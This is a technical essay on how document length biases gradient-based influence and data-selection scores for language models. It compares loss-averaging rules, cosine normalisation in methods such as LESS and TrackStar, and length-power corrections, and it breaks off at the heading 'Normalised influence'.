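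Differences in the amount of text cannot fully explain the results. On MMLU, the cosine selection beat the random one by 3.7 points with a seventh of the tokens, and it beat the raw selection by 2.9 points with only a third more tokens. Xia and colleagues also tried giving small datasets extra epochs and saw no improvement, but repeating short answers differs from training on new text. For BBH, a fairer test would be to keep taking examples from the raw ranking until they contain 1.37 million response tokens, and then train on them.

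## When a longer document really has more influence

A score that changes with document length is biased only if the document's effect on training does not change with length in the same way. That effect depends on how much weight the document had in the training run. Two common training rules weight the same documents very differently.

### Two ways to average a batch

Each training step normally uses a batch of several documents, and the trainer has to combine all their token losses into one number. Programmers call this loss reduction. Document averaging takes the mean loss within each document and then the mean across documents. Token averaging adds up every token loss in the batch and divides by the number of tokens. If the batch has $B$ documents and $N$ tokens in total, and document $i$ has summed gradient $G_i$ and averaged gradient $A_i$, the batch gradients are

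$$\text{document averaging: }\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_i A_i,\qquad \text{token averaging: }\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i G_i.$$

Suppose a batch contains one document of 10 tokens and one of 990.

| | Document averaging | Token averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each token in the short document | 1/20 | 1/1,000 |
| Weight of each token in the long document | 1/1,980 | 1/1,000 |
| Short document's share of the total weight | 50% | 1% |
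| Long document's share of the total weight | 50% | 99% |

When a long document supplies 99% of the tokens and a short one supplies the rest, document averaging gives each token in the short document 99 times the weight of a token in the long one. Token averaging gives all tokens equal weight.

By the one-step formula, a document lowers the query loss by the learning rate times $q\cdot A_i/B$ under document averaging, and times $q\cdot G_i/N$ under token averaging. The factor $1/B$ or $1/N$ is the same for every document in the batch, so it doesn't affect how they rank. The right gradient to use is therefore the averaged one, $A_i$, for a run that used document averaging and the summed one, $G_i$, for a run that used token averaging.

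With the values used earlier in the noise model, the short document's part of the batch gradient has norm 1.7 under document averaging, and the long document's part has norm 0.5. Under token averaging, the norms are 0.03 for the short document and 1.04 for the long one. In each case, the document with the larger norm actually moves the parameters farther.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the extra weight that token averaging gives to long responses as a hidden length bias. Here "bias" refers to a property of the training itself. Long documents really do have a larger effect in such a run, so an influence score should favour them too.

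*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another rule, which divides each response's summed loss by a fixed maximum length. Since the divisor is the same for every response, this rule also matches the summed gradient.

### Batches with different numbers of tokens

The factor $1/N$ is the same within a batch but can differ between batches. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, points out that token averaging gives each token a larger weight in a batch with fewer tokens. It proposes dividing every batch's summed loss by the same constant instead.

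This matters most when a trainer groups documents of similar length to avoid padding, the filler tokens that make sequences in a batch equally long. A batch of eight 10-token documents has 80 tokens, each with weight 1/80, while a batch of eight 990-token documents has 7,920 tokens, each with weight 1/7,920. Each token in the short documents therefore has 99 times the weight of a token in the long ones, as under document averaging. When all documents in a batch have the same length, averaging over tokens is the same as averaging over documents, so the averaged gradient can still be the right one to use for a run that nominally averages over tokens.

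*Rethinking Length-Based Training* also notes that Adam's updates depend on past gradients, not only on the weights in the loss. Adam's rescaling can offset some of the difference between batches, but documents in the same batch keep their relative weights.

### What trainers do now

Until October 2024, the trainer in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library could switch between the rules without the user noticing. The cause was gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into mini-batches that fit in memory and adds up their gradients before updating the model. The trainer averaged over the tokens in each mini-batch and then averaged the results, so every mini-batch had equal weight regardless of how many tokens it contained.

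Unsloth, which develops fine-tuning software, publicised the problem in *Bugs in LLM Training* on 15 October 2024. The next day, Hugging Face announced the correction in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation*, which is to divide the total loss by the number of non-padding tokens in all the accumulated mini-batches.

If each mini-batch held a single document, the old calculation was document averaging and the correction changed it to token averaging. With several documents per mini-batch, the old calculation was a mixture of the two. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* gives an example with 10 tokens in one mini-batch and 6 in the other. Averaging the two means gives each token in the first a weight of 1/20 and each token in the second a weight of 1/12, whereas token averaging gives every token 1/16. Matching the mixed rule would require dividing each document's summed gradient by the number of tokens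 in its mini-batch, which requires a record of which documents trained together.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes the same problem. Its developers tried several losses and learning rates on Llama 3.0 and chose to sum the token losses without dividing the total. Every token then has the same weight in every batch, so the summed gradient is an especially close match.

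The problem persisted in other training frameworks after the 2024 correction. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found it in verl, which had corrected it in November 2025, and in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, which still had it when the paper was written. They trace it to pretraining code, which packs text into equal blocks, so every mini-batch has the same number of tokens and averaging the mini-batch means gives the correct result.

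Fixing the averaging in OpenRLHF raised a mathematics model's average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, with a standard deviation of almost a point across three runs. After Limozin and colleagues had also repaired an unrelated optimiser bug, the same fix raised the score from 53.4 to 54.0. A developer would hardly notice gains this small, even though the weights of individual documents may have changed by a large factor. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor way to find out which averaging rule a run used.

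Token averaging is now the default in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The trainer counts prediction targets across all mini-batches, according to the *Gradient accumulation* page, and the *SFT Trainer* page for TRL, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, lists averaging across devices as the default too. Users who want document averaging can supply their own loss function, which must do its own normalisation, according to *Trainer features*.

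TRL also cuts each document to 1,024 tokens by default, including the prompt. If a prompt has 300 tokens, at most 724 response tokens affect training. For a long document, a score computed from the full response would include text the model was never trained on.

Some developers choose document averaging deliberately. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with token averaging in one stage and then averaging within each conversation in the next, so that long outputs dominate less. A score for the whole run would need summed gradients for the first stage and averaged gradients for the second. The formula would also have to keep the factors $1/N$ and $1/B$, because without them the two stages would be on different scales.

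*MusTBench* (2026), which fine-tunes models to answer questions about music, averages the loss within each answer, then within each type of question, and gives every type in the batch equal weight. In a batch with one multiple-choice question and seven requests for descriptions, the multiple-choice answer has half the total weight and each description has a fourteenth. The averaged gradient would therefore understate the multiple-choice answer's influence relative to a description's by a factor of seven.

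### Whether attribution software matches the training run

Software that computes influence scores has its own loss reduction, which may not match the trainer's. The documentation for Bergson, an open-source attribution library from the research group EleutherAI, lists a loss-reduction setting with the options "mean" and "sum", and "sum" is the default. That default matches the current one in Transformers, but not a run that used document averaging.

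*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces the library, does not discuss the setting. It describes an option to store a separate gradient for every token, from which a user could compute either version later. In *Kronfluence*, a library for the influence functions of Grosse and colleagues, users define the training task, including the loss, in their own code, so they have to match the reduction themselves.

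### Three questions about a document

People who ask about a document's influence may want to know what would change if the document were absent, how much effect it had per training token, or how strongly its content expresses the trait. Even a score that matches the training run measures only one of these.

The effect of removing a document depends on what happens to the rest of the batch. Quirke and colleagues describe removing a document by setting its loss weight to zero while keeping the data order and batch composition the same. If the divisor also stays the same, the other documents keep their weights. To first order, the removal then takes away the learning rate times $q\cdot G_i/N$ under token averaging, or times $q\cdot A_i/B$ under document averaging.

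Deleting the document and recalculating the average is different. In the two-document batch, deleting the long document under token averaging raises the weight of each token in the short one from 1/1,000 to 1/10. In general, let $w$ be the deleted document's share of the batch's weight and $R$ the gradient of the loss on the remaining documents. With the document, the batch gradient is $wA_i+(1-w)R$. Without it, the gradient is $R$. Deletion therefore raises the query loss after the step by approximately

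$$\eta\,w\;q\cdot(A_i-R).$$

Under token averaging, $w=T_i/N$, so a longer document still has a larger effect, but that effect also depends on how its tokens compare with the rest of the data. Suppose that in a large batch the average token has an inner product of 0.1 with the query. A 990-token document with 0.05 per token has a summed score of 49.5, while a 10-token document with 0.3 per token has a summed score of 3. Subtracting the 0.1 per token that the rest of the batch would have supplied changes these scores to −49.5 and 2. Deleting the long document would therefore strengthen the behaviour, despite its high summed score.

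The subtraction may hardly matter for a rare trait, since most of the data may have little to do with the query. It could change the ranking considerably for a query that nearly every document helps a little, as in Xia and colleagues' MMLU selection.

These formulas describe a single step. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that TracIn-style influence can be used to reason about leaving a document out of one optimisation step at a time, but not out of the whole training run. Later steps may reinforce or undo the difference, so testing the effect of removing a document requires retraining without it.

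The effect per training token is useful when computing time limits how much text a model can train on. Dividing the effect of zeroing a document's loss by its length gives these scores, without the shared factors:

| Question | Run with document averaging | Run with token averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of zeroing the document's loss | $q\cdot A_i$ | $q\cdot G_i$ |
| The same effect per token | $q\cdot A_i/T_i$ | $q\cdot A_i$ |

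The averaged score measures a document's whole effect if training averaged the loss within each document, and its effect per token if training weighted all tokens equally. In the first case, a per-token measure favours short documents even more strongly than the averaged score does, because each token in a short document received more weight during training.

How strongly a document expresses a trait depends on its text, not on how the trainer averaged the loss. For example, a 10-token reply might be malicious throughout, while a 990-token reply contains ten malicious tokens. If each malicious token has an inner product of 1 with the query and every other token has 0, both replies have a summed score of 10, but their averaged scores are 1 and about 0.01. If the run used token averaging, the two replies had equal effects, yet most readers would call the short one more malicious. Someone looking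 for dangerous passages might consider them equally important. A human or model judge can rate the text by whichever standard the researcher wants, whereas neither gradient score was designed to measure how strongly a text expresses a trait.

### Is the preference for short documents a failure?

Xia and colleagues found that averaged gradients favour short documents. They see this as a reason to select individual tokens, since some gradients within a document help and others don't. They say it is "not a failure of the influence formulation". Whether they are right depends on the question being asked and on the training run.

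Their defence is sound for a document's effect on a training step under document averaging, because tokens in short documents do have more weight and the formula correctly includes it. The noise model doesn't undermine this, since its noise is variation between tokens rather than measurement error. A short document that scores highly because of a few unusual tokens really does push the model in the direction the score indicates at that step.

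In their account of batches, they assume document averaging, which gives each document's averaged gradient a factor of $1/B$, and they conclude that batch size cannot change the ranking. Under token averaging, the factor would be $T_i/N$, which differs between documents, so the ranking could change. The influence formula would still be correct, but applying it to the averaged gradient would give the document's effect per token rather than its total effect.

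Correct scores for each document can also lead to a poor selection. Xia and colleagues note that their method assumes influences add up, so that two equally high-scoring documents improve the model twice as much as one. The influences of thousands of similar short answers probably don't add up this way. They also found that a lower loss on the target examples does not always mean better task performance. Either problem could explain why the short documents chosen by the raw inner product trained a worse model for BBH than random ones did, even if every score was accurate. Measuring the loss on the target examples after training on each selection would help separate the two explanations.

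The defence fails if the ranking is meant to show which documents express a trait most strongly. For that purpose, the few unusual tokens that put a short document at the top are sampling error, and the preference for short documents is a length bias regardless of how the model was trained.

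## Cosine similarity: what it removes and what remains

The usual remedy for length bias is to divide the score by the norms of the query and document gradients. This leaves the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1 however long the document is. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) normalise to counter length bias in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 instructions, saved a checkpoint every ten steps, and found that longer responses had smaller averaged gradients throughout training.

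### The LESS score

The best-known cosine score is the one in LESS, the selection method of Xia and colleagues. It starts with a warm-up run on a random 5% of the documents, which lasts four epochs and leaves a checkpoint after each. Adam keeps two running averages during training, $u$ for past gradients and $v$ for their squares, and LESS stores both. At each checkpoint it computes the averaged gradient $A$ of every document and converts it into the step that Adam would take:

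$$\Gamma(z)=\frac{u'}{\sqrt{v'+\epsilon}},\qquad u'=\frac{\beta_1u+(1-\beta_1)A}{1-\beta_1^{t}},\qquad v'=\frac{\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)A^2}{1-\beta_2^{t}}.$$

All operations work entry by entry. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both slightly below 1, set how much weight past gradients get. The number of steps so far is $t$, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The query gradient $\bar g(q)$ is the plain gradient, averaged over the examples of one subtask. It needs no conversion, because the model never trains on the query and the one-step formula uses only the slope of the query's loss. The score adds up the cosines at the checkpoints:

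$$\text{LESS}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\bar g_i(q),\,\Gamma_i(z)\big).$$

Here $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. Since no cosine exceeds 1, the learning rate alone limits what a checkpoint can contribute, whereas with raw inner products, a checkpoint with unusually large gradients could outweigh the others. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over four epochs, the checkpoints have weights in the ratio 7:5:3:1. Using four checkpoints instead of one raised the average score on the three target benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.3, compared with 46.0 for random selection.

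### Summing and averaging give the same cosine

The summed gradient $G$ is $T$ times the averaged gradient, and the factor $T$ cancels:

$$\cos(q,G)=\frac{q\cdot TA}{|q|\,|TA|}=\frac{q\cdot A}{|q|\,|A|}=\cos(q,A).$$

The ranking therefore doesn't change if the attribution software and the trainer use different loss reductions. But the same cancellation also removes real differences in weight between documents. In the batch with one document of 10 tokens and one of 990, the long document had half the total weight under document averaging and 99% under token averaging, yet its cosine is the same for both.

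The equality is exact for plain gradients and for gradients rescaled by fixed factors. Adam's step in LESS is an exception because it mixes the document's gradient with the stored average $u$. At the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$, the mixture is 0.9 times $u$ plus 0.1 times the document's gradient. Suppose $u$ has norm 0.5, so its term has norm 0.45. For a 1,000-token document, the gradient's term has norm about 0.1 if the gradient is averaged over tokens and about 105 if it is summed. The mixture therefore points mostly along past gradients when the gradient is averaged, and almost entirely along the document's own gradient when it is summed.

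If $v$ hardly changes, the stored part adds the same amount to every document's raw inner product and doesn't affect the ranking. In a cosine, the stored part also enters the norm, so the scores of documents with small gradients move towards the same value, the cosine of the stored average itself. Under averaging, these are mostly the long documents. Nikdan and colleagues separate the two parts and treat $v$ as fixed, reasoning that $\beta_2$ is very close to 1 and $v$ has settled after the warm-up. Normalising only the document's own part restores the exact equality.

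### Short documents are pulled towards zero

In the noise model, cosine similarity still depends on length, because the expected averaged score $q\cdot m$ is the same at every length but the norm is not. Dividing one by the other gives approximately

$$\cos(q,A)\approx\frac{q\cdot m}{|q|\sqrt{|m|^2+s^2/T}}=\frac{\cos(q,m)}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{s^2}{T\,|m|^2}}}.$$

The numerator is the cosine that the document would have without noise. The square root shrinks this cosine towards zero, most strongly for short documents. The table gives the attenuation factor, which is the fraction of the noiseless cosine that remains, again with $|m|=1$ and $s^2=100$. It also gives the standard deviation that noise causes in each kind of score, for a query of norm 1 and $\sigma=1$.

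| Length $T$ | Attenuation factor | Noise in the averaged score | Noise in the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

A three-token answer and a three-hundred-token answer with the same shared direction have the same expected averaged score, but the short answer's expected cosine is a fifth of the long one's. Negative cosines shrink too, so a short document that pushes against the behaviour looks less harmful than it is.

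In exchange, cosine similarity makes the effect of noise more even across document lengths. From 10 to 1,000 tokens, the noise's standard deviation falls by a factor of ten in the averaged score but by a factor of only about three in the cosine. In the earlier dataset of 10-token and 100-token documents with equal expected scores, short documents filled more than 99% of the top 1% under averaging. With cosines, taking each norm at its expected size, their share depends on the signal $q\cdot m$. If the signal is zero for every document, short documents make up about 35% of the top 1%. If it is 0.2 for every document, they make up about 5% of the top 1% and about 87% of the bottom 1%.

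Averaging ranked the documents A, B, C, and summing ranked them C, B, A. The cosines for A, B and C are 0.091, 0.157 and 0.143, which puts B, the 100-token document, first. With $\sigma=0.5$, as before, the gap of 0.014 between B and C is less than half the standard deviation of the difference between their cosines, so their order is unreliable.

Multiplying each cosine by $\sqrt{1+s^2/(T|m|^2)}$ would undo the attenuation, but if $|m|$ is the same for every document, it would also restore the ranking by averaged inner product, with short documents back at both ends. In this model, neither normalisation produces scores that are both unbiased for short documents and protected from their noise.

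Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the same factor for the average of a model's internal activations over the tokens of a text. They tested the formula without a language model, on random vectors with a shared direction, and the cosines rose with length as predicted. In four code models, the ratio of program lengths explained 52% to 75% of the variation in measured similarity between Python programs and programs in other languages. Their proof also assumes independent tokens, and activations are not gradients, so the size of the effect on influence scores remains unmeasured.

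If the noise in every pair of tokens had a correlation of 0.05, the factors at 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens would become 0.25, 0.38 and 0.41. This would reduce every document's cosine further but halve the gap between short and long documents.

### Documents the model has already learned

Cosine similarity divides out the gradient's norm, and so discards information about how much a document would move the model. Suppose a model has nearly memorised a document, and the document's gradient has shrunk to a hundredth of its former norm without changing direction. Another training step on that document would lower the query loss by only a hundredth as much as before, but the cosine would be the same. A developer choosing data for further training could waste effort on such documents. Someone tracing where a trait came from may prefer to keep them in the ranking, since a document's gradient can be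 small at the final checkpoint because the model learned from it earlier.

A document the model has learned keeps its cosine similarity only if the signal and noise in its gradient shrink by the same factor. In the noise model, if $|m|$ falls to a tenth of its original value and the noise stays the same, the length at which signal and noise contribute equally to the squared norm rises from 100 tokens to 10,000. The attenuation factor of a 1,000-token document then drops from 0.95 to 0.30.

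*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* justifies normalisation on other grounds. Its method, TrackStar, traces the factual answers of an eight-billion-parameter model to passages in its pretraining text. It sums a passage's token gradients, rescales each entry by its typical size, projects the result, applies an approximate Hessian and scales the vector to norm 1. The rescaling is the same for every passage, so here the final scaling to norm 1 removes any difference between summing and averaging.

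Normalisation suppresses outliers that recur for many queries. It is also equivalent to using $\ell$-relative influence, which ranks documents by how much they change the query's loss for a given change in the overall loss. A passage that alters the model's predictions on everything therefore gains no advantage from its size. This is a reasonable way to define how specific a document is to the query, but it does not measure the total effect of training on the document.

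Even so, normalisation increased the measured effect of the top-ranked passages. The TrackStar study ranked 365 million passages for each fact, took one extra training step on each of the top ten, and measured the change in the answer's probability. The average increase was 0.04% for passages ranked by inner product and 1.95% for those ranked by cosine. The study calls such gains somewhat surprising, since this test does not limit changes to the overall loss, and concludes that normalisation removes noise. Length was part of the problem, because without normalisation the method often retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large summed gradients.

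Some long passages still ranked highly after the correction. When the model wrongly answered "English" to a question about the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages was a website notice, repeated many times, saying that an entry was available only in English and other languages. The study's tentative explanation is that repeated, loosely relevant statements add up to a high similarity. This cannot be the whole explanation, because normalisation cancels a gradient's total size. Repetition can still raise the cosine by making more of the gradient point in one direction, which is the attenuation effect again.

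Other tests also favour the cosine over the raw inner product. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe documents among 10,000 harmless chats in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods. They measured how well each score found the unsafe documents by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Model | Inner product | Cosine | Inner product, with safe refusals added | Cosine, with safe refusals added |
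|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.522 | 0.584 | 0.326 | 0.466 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.550 | 0.686 | 0.302 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.567 | 0.234 | 0.442 |

The cosine was better in every case, but it lost accuracy when the harmless data included safe responses to toxic prompts, which resemble the unsafe documents in style. Jiao and colleagues don't break the results down by length, so the advantage may come from removing the effect of large gradients, whatever caused them.

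To test the scores, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, divided about 197,000 documents into ten groups by similarity to the query, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on the top 500 documents of each group, and measured the query loss. Training on groups with higher LESS scores generally led to lower losses. The ranking therefore predicts the effect of training to some extent, although the groups may also have differed in length.

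### Short responses in the query

Query length affects scores differently from document length. With a single query, the cosine divides every document's score by the same query norm, and noise in the query gradient shrinks all the expected scores by the same factor, so neither affects the ranking.

A trait query usually averages the gradients of several responses, so their norms affect the query's direction. Take two responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens whose gradients, averaged over tokens, are perpendicular and have norms of 3.3 and 1.05. The mean of the two points mostly along the short response's gradient. A document whose gradient points exactly in that response's direction would score 0.95, while one whose gradient points exactly in the long response's direction would score 0.30. Summing over tokens instead produces the opposite imbalance, with the short response contributing almost nothing.

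Scaling each response's gradient to norm 1 before averaging gives both documents a score of 0.71. This produces the same ranking as taking the cosine with each response separately and averaging the results. The short response is still less informative, because a larger share of its gradient is noise. LESS averages before it normalises, but only within a subtask, where answers tend to have similar lengths, so the imbalance is probably small there.

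Directly comparing scores for different queries raises another problem. LESS keeps a document's highest score over all subtasks, so a subtask with generally high cosines can dominate the selection. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, observed this with Llama-3-8B and seven target tasks, each represented by the same number of examples. MMLU, whose answers are the shortest, had the highest average scores, and more of the selected documents had their highest score on MMLU than on any other task. Training on the 10% of the data that LESS selected nevertheless gave an MMLU score of 64.7, compared with 64.9 for a random 10%.

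Across the six tasks other than IFEval, a test of following instructions, the average score and the length of the target answers had a correlation of −0.769. Across individual target examples, the correlation was only −0.083, and there was no clear negative relation within any task. With only six tasks, a correlation at least as strong as −0.769 would arise about 7% of the time if length and score were unrelated. The tasks also differ in subject, format and difficulty. The result is weak evidence that query length affects the score, but it is a reason to check.

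The noise model predicts the opposite sign, since a short query's noise should lower its cosines. Averaging token gradients only divides their sum by $T$, so it cannot change the direction of the result, although Dai and colleagues suggest that it may bias the direction as well as the norm. The mix of tokens is a more plausible cause. The first and last tokens account for more of a short answer's gradient, and every document has a first and a last token, so a short answer's gradient could be slightly more similar to those of all documents.

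Their method, BIDS, makes the scores comparable by standardising them for each query. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of document $i$ against target example $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of all documents' scores against that example, the new score is

$$S'_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Suppose scores against one query average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and scores against another average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. A score of 0.011 against the first query standardizes to 0.5, while a score of 0.003 against the second standardizes to 4. The second document is more exceptional for its query, though its raw score is lower.

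BIDS then selects documents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most exceeds the current selection's average on some target example. At a budget of 10%, its average score over the seven tasks was 46.0, compared with 44.4 for LESS and 44.9 for random selection. Removing the one-at-a-time step lowered the score to 45.6, and also removing the standardisation lowered it to 45.0, so each part contributed about half a point.

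The standardisation corrects for differences between queries, including any that come from their length, but not for document length. For each query, it subtracts one constant from every document's score and divides the result by another, which leaves the order of the documents unchanged. A trait represented by a single averaged gradient has only one query, so its ranking is the same before and after.

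### Targets with short answers

The responses selected by cosine similarity for MMLU averaged about 15 tokens, compared with 105 in the whole pool, probably because MMLU's answers are single letters. Attenuation lowers the scores of short documents more than those of long ones, so it cannot be the cause. With the values used above, a 15-token document keeps 36% of its cosine and a 105-token document keeps 72%, so the short document's shared direction must match the query twice as well to get the same score.

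Xia and colleagues report that the selected data came mostly from FLAN V2, and they consider this intuitive for a multiple-choice target. If a preference for short documents comes from the target itself, adjusting the norm would not remove it.

Long targets can have the opposite effect. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) selected from a pool of worked mathematical solutions, using other long solutions as targets. The 10,000 documents that LESS chose averaged about 7,100 tokens, compared with 6,000 for a random selection. If noise and signal are equal at 100 tokens, the attenuation factor is close to 1 at both lengths, so a preference for longer documents would have to come from the direction of the gradients.

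Lee and colleagues also examined what determines a cosine ranking. Their query was a set of solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For a control query, they replaced each solution with one of similar length and loss from outside the target set. After they subtracted the average gradient, the two queries gave very similar rankings of the same 30,000 documents, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.28 after they also removed the 50 directions in which the documents' gradients varied most. Removing 50 random directions made almost no difference.

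The two strongest directions had correlations of 0.61 and 0.66 with document length, and similar correlations with the loss. Cosine rankings can therefore reflect broad features of a text, including its length. It is unclear how much of this is due to length alone, because the control also matched the loss and both sets of solutions were mathematics.

Whether the selection of short documents for MMLU is biased depends on how those documents affect training. If they lower the loss on single-letter answers more than long documents do, their scores are accurate for that target, but they may still teach the answer format more than the subject matter. That could help a model that handles the format poorly and do little for one that already handles it well, which would fit the mixed results. With Llama-2-7B, LESS gained 3.7 points over random selection, but Jiao and colleagues found no gain with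 Llama 3 8B, which scored 60.0 with LESS and averaged 60.2 across three random selections. They also used a different pool of documents, so the model may not be the only reason the results differ.

The control that Lee and colleagues used for AIME would work here too. Replacing the MMLU examples with trivial multiple-choice questions that also have single-letter answers would keep the format but remove the need for subject knowledge. If the same documents still ranked highest, the ranking would mainly reflect the format.

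## Dividing by length and other explicit corrections

Cosine similarity divides a document's score by the norm of its gradient. An explicit correction divides by a quantity the researcher chooses in advance, usually a function of document length. Documents of the same length then get the same correction and keep their relative order. A document whose gradient is unusually large for its length keeps that advantage, which cosine similarity would remove.

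### Powers of the length

The simplest corrections divide the summed-gradient score by a power of the length:

$$S_a=\frac{q\cdot G}{T^{a}}.$$

With $a=0$ this is the summed score. With $a=1$ it is the averaged score, which is what people mean by per-token normalisation. In the noise model, where each token gradient is a shared direction $m$ plus independent noise, the expected score and its standard deviation are

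$$\mathbb{E}[S_a]=T^{1-a}\,(q\cdot m),\qquad \mathrm{SD}(S_a)=\sigma\,T^{1/2-a}.$$

At $a=1/2$ the standard deviation is $\sigma$ at every length, so short and long documents without the trait, for which $q\cdot m=0$, have the same spread of scores. In the earlier dataset, where a tenth of the documents had 10 tokens and the rest had 100, short documents would make up a tenth of the top 1%, compared with more than 99% under averaging.

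But for documents that do have the trait, the expected score now grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If every document in that dataset has a signal of 0.2 per token and $\sigma=1$, the expected scores are 0.63 for the short documents and 2 for the long ones. The short documents then make up about 0.1% of the top 1% and 77% of the bottom 1%, even though the trait is just as strong per token in both groups.

No single exponent $a$ removes both effects, because the expected score is independent of length only at $a=1$ and the noise only at $a=1/2$. Dividing by some other function of length doesn't help, since any divisor changes the expected score and the noise by the same factor. Their ratio is always $\sqrt{T}\,(q\cdot m)/\sigma$, where the factor of $\sqrt{T}$ arises because a longer document provides more tokens from which to estimate the signal.

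The choice of $a$ therefore depends on the question. The averaged score estimates the signal per token, while the score at $a=1/2$ measures how much evidence there is of any signal. A 10-token document with a signal of 1 per token and a 1,000-token document with a signal of 0.1 per token both have an expected score of 3.2 at $a=1/2$. The two common training rules correspond to $a=1$ (document averaging) and $a=0$ (token averaging), so a score at $a=1/2$ is useful for detecting a trait but doesn't estimate what a training step did.

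The three invented documents from before, with 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, get these scores:

| Exponent | A (10 tokens) | B (100) | C (1,000) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | 3 | 22 | 150 | C, B, A |
| $a=1/2$ | 0.95 | 2.2 | 4.7 | C, B, A |
| $a=1$ | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | A, B, C |
| $a=2$ | 0.030 | 0.0022 | 0.00015 | A, B, C |

At $a=1/2$ the order is the same as under summing, but C's score is only five times A's instead of fifty. The order reverses completely between $a=0.83$ and $a=0.87$, and B comes first for part of that range. Someone who tuned the exponent until the ranking looked sensible could get almost any order from these three documents.

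The noise at $a=1/2$ is also equal across lengths only if it is independent between tokens. If the noise in every pair of tokens had a correlation of 0.05, its standard deviation in the corrected score would be 1.2, 2.4 and 7.1 times $\sigma$ for documents of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, and long documents without the trait would be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. Scoring the documents against several unrelated queries would show whether the noise grows with length in this way, because most of the spread in those scores should be noise.

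Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, use both summed and per-token versions of a score that needs no gradients. They study models that acquire a trait, such as a preference for owls, from number sequences written by another model whose system prompt describes that trait. Their score is the log-probability of a response under that prompt minus its average log-probability under neutral prompts. The summed version corresponds to $a=0$, and the per-token version, which divides the sum by the number of tokens, corresponds to $a=1$. They prefer the per-token version for comparing responses of different lengths, but the two versions ranked their Qwen model's responses very similarly. Number sequences probably vary much less in length than ordinary fine-tuning data, so the two versions may agree less closely on ordinary data.

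### Dividing an average by length again

The row with $a=2$ shows the effect of dividing an averaged score by $T$. This mistake is easy to make because dividing by length is the right correction for a summed score that grows with length, but averaging already divides by $T$. In the example, A's score is twice C's under averaging and 200 times C's after the second division.

In the noise model, the second division makes the expected score fall as $1/T$ and the noise as $T^{-3/2}$, so short documents dominate both ends of the ranking even more than before. Correcting a preference for short documents would instead require multiplying the averaged score by something that grows with $T$. The one legitimate use of the twice-divided score is as a measure of the effect per token in a run that averaged the loss within each document.

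Attribution software can either sum or average the loss over tokens, so checking which it does is useful before correcting for length. Scoring one document under both settings is enough, because the two scores should differ by a factor of exactly $T$ if the gradients are plain.

### Multiplying by the logarithm of length

Panigrahi and colleagues multiply the averaged gradient by a slowly growing function of length. With $\Pi$ for the random projection that shrinks the gradient, they use

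$$h=\log(T)\;\Pi A.$$

The logarithm offsets the decline in norms that they measured and also fits the noise model surprisingly well. With the values used throughout, $|m|=1$ and $s^2=100$, the averaged norm times $\ln T$ stays between 6.4 and 7.7 for documents of 3 to 1,000 tokens. Over that range, the correction works much like a cosine that divides by the typical norm for a document's length instead of the document's own norm.

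It therefore has much the same drawback as the cosine. The expected score is $\log(T)\,(q\cdot m)$, so a 300-token answer has about five times the expected score of a 3-token answer with the same signal per token. Documents A, B and C score 0.69, 1.01 and 1.04. The difference between B and C is far smaller than the noise in either score.

The formula gives any single-token response a score of zero, whatever its gradient, because $\log 1=0$. This matters for multiple-choice data, where an answer may consist of one letter and perhaps an end token. Using $\log(1+T)$ would avoid the problem but would also change the correction for other short documents.

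Panigrahi and colleagues designed the correction for GRACE, a score that rates a teacher model by the student's gradients on the teacher's responses, not for ranking single documents. GRACE averages the squared norms of $h$ after giving more weight to directions in which the student's gradients rarely point. A low score indicates a good teacher, so without the logarithm, teachers that write long solutions would tend to look better because longer responses give smaller gradients. The teachers' average lengths on GSM8K range from 138 to 332 tokens, and across that range the factor increases the squared norm by 39%.

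GRACE had a rank correlation of up to 86% with the student's performance after training. This is good evidence for the score as a whole, but the score also depends on the reweighting of directions, so the correlation doesn't show how much the logarithm contributed.

### Normalised influence

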